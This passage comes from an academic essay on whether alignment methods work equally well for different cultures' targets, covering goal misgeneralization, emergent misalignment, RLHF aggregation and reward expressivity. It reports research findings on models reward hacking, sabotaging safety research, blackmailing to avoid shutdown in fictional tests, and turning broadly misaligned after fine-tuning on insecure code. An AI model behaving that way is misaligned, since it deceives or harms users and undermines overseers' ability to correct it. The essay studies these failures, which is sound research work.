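### The targets people actually propose

A method's failure to do equally well on every conceivable target shows little on its own, because most conceivable targets amount to a coin toss for each separate case, and no society has ever held one. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems share a good deal of structure and are much simpler than random ones, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. Goldblum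 and colleagues rearranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks into images and found that networks designed for vision still generalized on them. A single method may therefore do well on many seemingly unrelated targets.

Doing well on many targets is still short of parity. Goldblum and colleagues use a guarantee of this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

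Here K is the complexity of the rule that the system has learned and n is the number of examples. To keep the last term at a fixed size as K grows, n has to grow roughly in proportion. By this guarantee, a rule twice as long needs about twice as many examples. (It is an upper limit, so a system may need fewer.)

The length of a rule's description depends on what the learner already knows. A model that has read thousands of books on utilitarianism may need only a sentence to identify that theory, but may need a long explanation to identify a code that few people have written down. For example, many Aboriginal Australian communities avoid speaking the name of someone who has recently died. The rule is short, but an assistant following it has to know who has died and how long the silence should last, and people may never have written either down. Goldblum and colleagues did not test moral codes,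 so extending their argument to them is only an inference, but it suggests that parity fails between cultures as well as between abstract theories.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides some experimental evidence that the quality of supervision depends on more than its accuracy. The experimenters trained strong models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places, and the results varied widely. When the errors were random, the strong model learned the task despite them. When the errors were easy to predict, as when the longest prompts had the wrong label, it quickly learned the errors. In an extreme version, where each prompt displayed the weak model's answer, the standard method recovered almost none of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about a fifth in the original tasks. The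 errors were artificial, and every question had a right answer. Even so, two societies with equally reliable raters might get systems of different quality if one group's mistakes are more predictable.

Researchers could find out how large the differences are by starting with one model and one method, collecting targets from many societies, letting people from each society judge the results, and comparing how much data each target needs. A twofold difference would be an inconvenience that more funding could fix, but a hundredfold difference would mean that some societies could not in practice get the system they wanted, even though the method worked for them in principle.

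LaCroix argues that every case of misalignment is relative to a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. This is compatible with separation, since M(T, D) is relative to T by construction. A more serious problem for separation is his claim that including more principals complicates the objective, and that a better specified objective may need so much data and optimization that people find the system harder to check. He contrasts this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow objective and few people with a direct stake. If he is right, it is harder to align a system to a target that has to serve a diverse public than to one that serves a single client, whatever either of them values.

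### A target thin enough to share

Someone could accept all of this and reply that the differences don't matter where the stakes are highest, because avoiding catastrophe needs only a thin target that nearly everyone shares. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this idea when they say that most people do not want all life on Earth destroyed, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relies on it in assuming that questions about values can be settled later. The idea is close to what Gabriel calls a minimalist conception of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, without trying to find the best scheme. If everyone has the same target, a method need not work equally well for different ones, so parity is unnecessary where the reply applies.

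LaCroix doubts that there is such a target. He argues that as the number of people grows, the overlap between their specific preferences shrinks to nothing, and that what everyone does share, such as "justice" or "welfare", is too abstract to guide a machine. The point about overlap is right for a target meant to capture what everyone wants. But a thin target requires agreement only about what nobody could accept, and people with no favourite dish in common can still agree that food should not be poisoned.

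His point about abstraction is harder to answer. Nearly everyone would call human extinction a catastrophe, but people might disagree about a world in which machines run everything and everyone lives comfortably under a single permanent government. Gabriel's summary of his article, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), suggests that people who did not know their position in society would plausibly want AI to be safe, open to human control and widely beneficial. They could agree on human control and still disagree about which humans should have it.

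A thin target, such as avoiding catastrophe, also needs data and a test. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumes that a future model will have some concept, such as honesty, that is natural enough for researchers to draw out and that extends to new cases in a way people would endorse. If "catastrophe" is not such a concept for the model, agreement on the target won't help researchers train it. A thin target also isn't enough to make a system useful, since a machine that is switched off causes no catastrophes. A clinic that wants its assistant to book appointments has to give it a further target, and people who agreed on the thin one may disagree about that.

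## Goal misgeneralization under different targets

A clinic that has decided on its target and collected faultless records may still get an assistant that pursues something else. If the clinic closes on Saturday and Sunday, its records fit both "book when the clinic is open" and "book from Monday to Friday". The assistant may learn either rule, and the staff won't find out which until the owners open a branch in Cairo, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday. If the assistant books patients there on a Friday, when the branch is closed, it has kept its skill at booking but is using it for the wrong goal.

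### How the data leave the goal open

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism in general terms. Training searches a large family of functions for one that scores well on the training data. Two functions may both score well yet act differently in situations the data didn't cover. Which one training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias and on chance factors such as the network's random starting values. A failure in such a situation counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still capable of the intended task, so an agent that merely gets stuck doesn't qualify.

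Their simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights for a woman called Alice. It gives each flight a score:

score = a × price + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for any other. Alice dislikes all three things, and stops most of all, so her own weights are a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3. In one record she takes a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a night flight with one stop at a price of 4. Her weights give these flights −10 and −12, which predicts her choice. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 give them 9 and 1, which predicts it too. An assistant that learns those weights will favour expensive flights at night. The records contain no errors, but they never show Alice choosing between two non-stop flights. (A traveller who sleeps well on planes and earns air miles on every dollar might be delighted with the same assistant.)

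### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

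When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They note that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems.

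As with the boat in CoastRunners, whether the agent has failed depends on the target. Suppose one team wants a coin collector and another wants a courier that reaches the far end of every level. If both use the same code and training levels, they get the same agent. When it runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the first team records a failure and the second a success. Whether a remedy helps also depends on the target. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent sought the coin far more often once they had placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure with a different training algorithm and fixed it by scattering coins over the last fifth of the level. If the courier team copied either remedy, it would make an agent that already did what the team wanted worse at its task. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek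 the coin in new levels without any information about rewards there, which is an improvement only for people who want a coin collector.

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use has a part on which both teams could agree. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and acts like something with a goal. To test for a goal, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

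p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules of reaction d

η is the weight each goal or rule has before anyone looks at the path. If the first number is larger, a goal explains the path better than a set of reflexes does. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to the wrong square counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as a policy that reached the right one. For a policy that had memorized a single route and wandered when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07.

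The requirement of low reward depends on what the designers wanted, but this calculation doesn't. However, somebody has to supply the list of possible goals and their weights. In the grid world, every square could count equally, but Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful list is generally hard to define. An observer whose list leaves out honouring the dead might classify a family that puts rice on the floor for that purpose as a faulty device.

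Shah and colleagues describe a game in which varied training doesn't help an agent if it rarely includes conditions that are common in testing. The agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster hits it, and can pick up shields. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had encountered levels without monsters, did almost as well as one trained on 200-step games.

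Designers can vary only the conditions they think of. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions always stay constant during training, such as the absence of a world war or the low price of clean water in developed countries. Engineers who grew up where water was scarce would probably notice that assumption sooner, just as engineers in Cairo would not have assumed a Saturday and Sunday weekend. So a team's background may affect which misgeneralizations it prevents, although misgeneralization works the same way for every team.

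When a model is trained on people's judgments instead of points, even the intended goal may be unclear. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to "give an informative answer" from innocent questions, where that goal matches the intended one. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the model had learned what they taught it. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

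### What a language model brings with it

The agents in these games learned from images and points, without any human writing. If an agent prefers colour to shape, the cause is the network, the training procedure or the game. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text about what people admire and despise, so the meaning of an act may influence what else the model learns from it.

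Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompt evoked coding. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and in a model with only half a billion parameters. With three new training datasets, its small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained coherent 99% of the time.

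A control experiment suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues kept the code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. This is probably because giving flawed code to a trusting user implies bad intentions, unless the user asked for flawed code to teach with.

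In another variant, Betley and colleagues trained a model to continue lists of numbers. The training answers favoured numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Misalignment appeared only when the test questions resembled the training examples. This looks like the clearest case of cultural meaning affecting a model, because the associations vary between cultures. The number 666 is sinister to readers of the Book of Revelation but a compliment in Chinese internet slang, while many people in China and Japan avoid 4 because it sounds like the word for death. However, the lists may instead have carried a hidden signal that didn't depend on what the numbers mean to people. A language model instructed to be evil wrote them, and Dubiński and colleagues cite other work in which models pass on traits through hidden signals in their data. An experimenter could test this by training a model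 on numbers that are unlucky only in Chinese.

The size of these effects is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that effect disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The phenomenon seems real, but comparing percentages from different laboratories tells us little.

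### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the researchers added a statement to the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the statement interrupts a link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from its original training text.

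In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated both results with a Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, while those whose prompts permitted cheating scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. A team at the UK AI Security Institute had found no measurable benefit from permitting cheating in the models it tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the setup.

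It may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the "educational" version of the flawed code. Its misalignment was close to zero on ordinary questions, but averaged 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. (GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.) So a harmless framing may teach a model to behave well in general while leaving some bad behaviour tied to the framing itself.

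Jose and Stastny then tried to change the meaning of cheating before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in software. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its training runs ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

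They had more success teaching the model an association it did not already have. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers favour consequentialist ethics, the view that results make an act right or wrong. A model trained on these documents that then learned to cheat gave markedly more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone. This is the most direct evidence here that associations in text can determine which way a model generalizes, although it comes from one model and one set of tasks. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to adapt a finished model to another culture, because an old association survived 200 million tokens (word fragments) of text contradicting it, even though new ones took hold.

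### Teaching reasons along with behaviour

Good behaviour may spread in the same way. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this, mostly by giving Claude Sonnet 4 further training. It measured how often the model chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in scenarios that tempted it to.

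The first training set contained about 10,000 examples, much like the test, in which the assistant resisted temptation. It reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A set of conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should act), the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

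Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on the way AIs are portrayed in its pretraining text, and that much of this portrayal comes from science fiction. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a society's stories about machines contribute to the problem. Japanese children had Astro Boy, a robot who protects people, three decades before American cinema produced the Terminator. A model trained mostly on Japanese text might fall back on a better portrayal of AI, or on much the same one, since Japanese fiction has menacing robots too.

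The reasons that worked best also expressed particular moral views. The most effective instruction for generating examples described an assistant that opposes deception and argues loudly against unjust rules, but leaves the decision to humans. Some people would prefer an assistant that obeys quietly, and others would prefer one that refuses on grounds of conscience. The same technique might teach either, but Kutasov and colleagues tested only Anthropic's principles and warn that other organizations may get different results. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of similar documents often did not survive further training, although they did at Anthropic.

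### One mechanism or different problems

These experiments support two readings. One is that models learn the same way from any culture's material, by connecting an act with the kind of character who would do it in that culture and then behaving like that character elsewhere. The other is that the problem itself differs between cultures, because the same training example can be harmless in one and corrupting in another.

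Studies of model internals support a general mechanism for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined a Qwen model and found a small set of internal directions that were present before the harmful training and shared across four unrelated training subjects. Suppressing these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that separately trained models rely on some of the same components. But OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that its "toxic persona" feature was not very active in models trained on human-written answers, some of which were wrong, so the mechanism may not cover every case.

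These results show that different kinds of harm share a mechanism within a model, but not that different cultures' moral norms do. Most of the experiments use acts that almost everyone condemns, such as poisoning a recipe or planting a flaw in somebody's software. An exception is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, which describes a model trained on vulgar but otherwise sound answers. Swearing is bad manners, but many moral codes don't consider it wrong. The training affected more than the model's choice of words, but its effects differed in kind from those of training on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues likewise found, across 8 models and 13 training datasets, that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

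The evidence so far fits the general mechanism better, but the two readings are closer than they seem. If a model generalizes through an act's associations, the same mechanism will produce different failures from different texts. A Chinese and an American laboratory could explain emergent misalignment the same way and still need different lists of training data to watch for. If one list were much longer, alignment would be harder for that laboratory, and what the previous section called parity would fail.

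### What a test across languages would show

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* comes closest to such a test. It describes training Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and checking for misalignment in eight languages of different types. The experiment can show whether misconduct learned in English spreads to other languages, but not whether speakers of those languages would have produced a model with different associations, because all the languages share one network.

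*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that the languages inside a multilingual model depend on one another, so training in one affects the rest. This sharing is a serious obstacle, but it is uneven. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful requests in Hausa, Twi and Amharic mostly formed their own clusters inside the models, outside the region that marked a request as unsafe in English.

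A better test would start with two models, each trained mainly on text in a different language. The experimenters would train both models on an act that the two societies condemn equally, such as poisoning a recipe, and on acts that only one of them condemns. They would match the length of the answers, given what Rao and colleagues found, and have people from both societies judge the results. No published experiment seems to have done this.

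If the poisoned recipes corrupted both models, and each of the other acts corrupted only the model trained on text that condemned it, that would be good evidence that the same mechanism operates in both models but its effects depend on each society's norms. If an act corrupted both models although only one society condemned it, cultural meaning would matter less than the experiments with numbers and permission suggest. The most troubling result for the neutrality claim would be if the poisoned recipes corrupted only one model. The experimenters would then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a difference in the models' size or the quality of their training text, before attributing the result to culture.

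## Which values reward-based and preference-based training can represent

Whatever text a language model first learns from, developers usually finish by training it on people's judgments. They ask people to choose between answers and turn the choices into a single score, which the model learns to maximize. Values taught this way, such as honesty, piety and equal treatment, have to be expressed through those choices and that score, and some may not fit. It matters whether a value is excluded by a mathematical limit or by a convention among developers, because a team with other values could change the convention.

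### From choices to scores

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
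3. The language model answers new prompts, gets a score from the reward model for each answer, and adjusts to score higher.

The third step also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the version that the first step produced. Without this penalty, the model might find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which u(a) is the score of answer a:

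P(a rater prefers a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 3, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

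The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose answer a over answer b. The best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether all 100 raters were unsure and leaned slightly towards a, or 60 people from one country were certain of a and 40 from another were certain of b. A team that recorded who chose what could tell these cases apart, but the standard reward model receives only the prompts and the answers.

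OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, and over 96% of its data was in English. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only their particular tastes, Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The small gap suggests that the models hadn't just learned individual quirks, but it is little evidence about other cultures because all the contractors had passed the same screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

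### Whether maximizing favours one kind of ethics

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis partly because reinforcement learning, the third step of this procedure, maximizes a total. This method best suits theories that judge acts by their consequences, such as act utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total happiness.

Gabriel argues that some moral theories fit reward-based training less well. A satisficing theory requires only that people have enough of certain goods, but a running total of reward doesn't mark the point at which they have enough. A theory of rights forbids some acts however much good they would do, whereas in a sum a large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to test its reasons, such as by asking whether everyone could act on them. Gabriel wrote in 2020 that this was well beyond most artificial agents. This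 part of his argument is now the most dated, because chatbots can discuss such tests at length, although discussing a test is different from acting on its result.

A numerical example shows the problem with representing rights as rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent on a bridge that must decide whether to push one person off to save several who are drowning. If its designers set the reward at −100 for pushing and +30 for each rescue, the agent will push someone to save four people but not to save three. Someone who believes in rights would object to any such exchange rate.

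One reply is that a reward need not depend on consequences. In RLHF, raters judge the answer itself, and they can mark down a lie because it is a lie. OpenAI at first asked its raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It instead asked, for example, whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. A strict Kantian could judge these things without predicting anything, because they depend only on what the answer says. The model still maximizes a score, but the score can measure how well an answer follows a rule.

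*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, classifies designs of this kind as deontological (based on duties), even though they optimize a utility function. It also counts any design without explicit rules as consequentialist, and most of the papers it covers don't state their ethical framework. Its categories are therefore better evidence that both kinds of design exist than of how common each is.

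Moral philosophers have a more general version of this reply. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be restated in terms of consequences by counting whatever it treats as relevant to right and wrong as relevant to the ranking of outcomes. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* restates an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. The lies must be her own, because otherwise she ought to tell one lie to prevent two of someone else's. Brown, in *Consequentialize This*, denies that every theory can be restated this way. For example, some theories allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but a ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top.

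Infinite disvalue is also difficult to implement. In practice, engineers would use a large finite penalty, which works only until the benefits of lying exceed it. If the penalty is 1,000, for example, 1,001 benefits worth 1 each outweigh a lie. If engineers could make the penalty infinite, every action with any chance of leading to a lie would be infinitely bad, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk of lying to a certain lie.

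Constrained optimization avoids this by keeping the rule out of the sum. The agent maximizes one quantity, such as the number of patients it books, while keeping another, such as its rate of truthful statements, above a fixed level. Gabriel calls this perhaps the most promising approach to rights, but he notes that designers must fully specify the constraints in advance and that trained systems tend to respect them only approximately.

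For satisficing, he points to quantilizers, an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer starts with a distribution P of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the probability of choosing an action x in that fraction as P(x)/q. If q is one tenth, an action that people take once in 10,000 cases is chosen at most once in 1,000, so a bizarre and disastrous plan stays rare.

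*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with only one rotten. But how many are rotten depends on where the designers get P. If they copy it from the officials of a town where bribery is normal, many of the apples may be rotten, and the officials may not think of them as rotten. Separately, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the general strategy of optimizing less strongly because it would reduce performance too much.

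A weaker form of Gabriel's argument therefore holds. Reward maximization doesn't exclude rights or satisficing, but a utilitarian can use the ordinary tools as they are, while non-utilitarians have to add something to them, which may reduce performance.

### What a single reward cannot express

Some tasks are provably impossible, rather than just inconvenient, to express as a standard reward. Standard rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the agent's current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation), not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter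 which. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A case with only two situations shows why. In some countries doctors tell a patient about a grave diagnosis directly, while in others they tell the family first. Suppose a hospital with two wards lets its AI assistant follow either custom, as long as it follows the same one on both wards. If telling patients first on both wards is a best policy, then telling the patient first must score at least as well as telling the family first on each ward. If telling families first on both wards is equally good, the reverse must also hold. The two acts therefore tie on each ward, so an assistant that tells patients first on one ward and families first on the other scores just as well as one that follows a single custom, even though this breaks the hospital's rule.

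The hospital could pick one custom and reward it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms that a Markov reward can make any single fixed policy the best one. The obstacle arises only if someone accepts several ways of behaving and insists on consistency, as a company with customers in many countries would naturally want to do.

Including more in the description of the situation can also avoid the problem. If the assistant's record of the first ward shows which custom that ward follows, the reward on the second ward can depend on that custom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that use the same set of situations as the environment. Similarly, the reward can depend on the agent's promises if the description records them. In RLHF, the reward model scores an answer together with its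 prompt, so it can penalize a model for breaking a promise made three lines earlier, but not one made to the same user last month.

Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each of many small environments. In nearly every environment, they found tasks that no reward could express. They provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or determines that none exists. A designer can therefore check whether a reward exists for a small, fully described problem, but nobody has a full description of the world in which a chatbot works.

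Skalse and Abate proved a related result for agents that have to balance several values. Suppose each value has its own reward, and policies are ranked by all of them together. A single reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving one value strict priority over another, maximizing the value that does worst, counting how many values reach an acceptable level, or maximizing one value subject to a minimum for another. This list is close to Gabriel's and includes both rights and satisficing.

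A clinic must adopt one of three timetables. The first gives two groups of patients welfare of 10 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 10, and the third gives them 4 and 4. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group will choose the third. If the clinic instead ranks the timetables by a weighted sum of the groups' welfare, with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, they score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4w₁ + 4w₂. The better of the first two always scores at least 5w₁ + 5w₂, so no weighting selects the third.

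The clinic could reward the third timetable directly, but only if it already knew that it wanted that one. Skalse and Abate also require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as put the best one first, because training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment. The philosophers' device has the same problem. A restated theory of rights may agree with the original about which acts are wrong, but an engineer also needs to know which of two wrong acts is worse.

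All of these limits come from using a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can pick out any set of fixed policies, including both of the hospital's acceptable customs. The theorems hold in every country, but they matter less to people who already judge actions by a weighted sum of values.

### Pooling raters is a vote

Disagreement among raters is another problem, because the reward model has to combine their judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training does this by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof shows that Bradley–Terry scores put answers in the same order as their Borda counts if data is unlimited, pairs of answers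 are drawn evenly at random, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. Answer A tells her to follow her own ambitions, B tells her to talk it over with her parents before deciding, and C tells her to do as they wish. Sixty raters rank the answers A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column:

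| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. Many people would welcome this, since nobody ranks B last. But if C, which no rater puts first, were removed, the reward model would be trained only on comparisons in which A beats B by 60 to 40, and A would win. In InstructGPT's second step, the model itself wrote most of the answers that raters compared, so the kinds of answer a model tends to write can affect which values win.

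The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If 21 of the 60 raters who favour A pretend to like B least, B's sum falls to 1.19 and A wins. Contractors who rate thousands of answers probably don't bother, but an organized group that wanted to change a chatbot's views might.

Preference comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. If eight users in ten lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grants and the other two gain 20, mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. Yet the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that leave them out.

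Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm that receives only choices between pairs can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data. Standard training does get the order right when disagreement has the same pattern for every answer, as it might if raters were merely careless. To overcome the limit, a team would have to ask people how strongly they feel and assume that a "7 out of 10" means the same in Seoul as in São Paulo.

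Under the theorem, a team can use a different voting rule, but it has to use one. Majority rule picks A here and the Borda count picks B. A team can describe these options mathematically but can't use mathematics to choose between them. The same is true of measures of fairness, many of which provably conflict. Teams that use the standard method have chosen a voting rule, though probably few of them think of it as a choice.

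### Preferences in place of values

Even if all raters agreed, their preferences might be a poor guide to what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects all four claims of the "preferentist" approach: that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and that it is aligned with many people if it satisfies their preferences taken together.

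Some of their objections concern what a preference can represent. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. A small bonus, such as a free plane ticket, would sway an indifferent person, but this one would still be torn. The Bradley–Terry formula can't express the difference. If people in this position choose at random, it gives the two options equal scores.

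Preference comparisons also leave out people's reasons. Two raters may prefer the same frank answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short, and their choices don't indicate which quality the reward model should learn to reward. As with Alice's flights, the difference appears only in a new case, such as a question whose honest answer is long.

A related problem arises when a system learns from what people do. Suppose a shopkeeper closes every Saturday and loses a day's income. An observer might infer that he values the Sabbath, or that he wants to maximize his income and keeps making the same mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out even absurd readings, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own desires. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would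 help a system recognize a hurried decision, but engineers would still have to decide which departures from a model count as errors, and a secular engineer might well count the shopkeeper's Sabbath observance as one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A tutoring program would then aim to be a good tutor, even when the pupil would rather just have the answers. This seems right for tutors, although people also disagree about what a good tutor does, such as how bluntly to correct a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that current practice confuses judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. A team could begin to correct this without changing the formula, by asking raters "Which answer is more honest?" instead of "Which do you prefer?"

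Much of preferentism is therefore habit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which Andrew Smart and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to measure how widespread the habit is. It reports that 82% of the 94 papers it examined use preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% use utility maximization, and 90% treat values as measurable. It also finds that 79% leave values undefined and 91% name no group.

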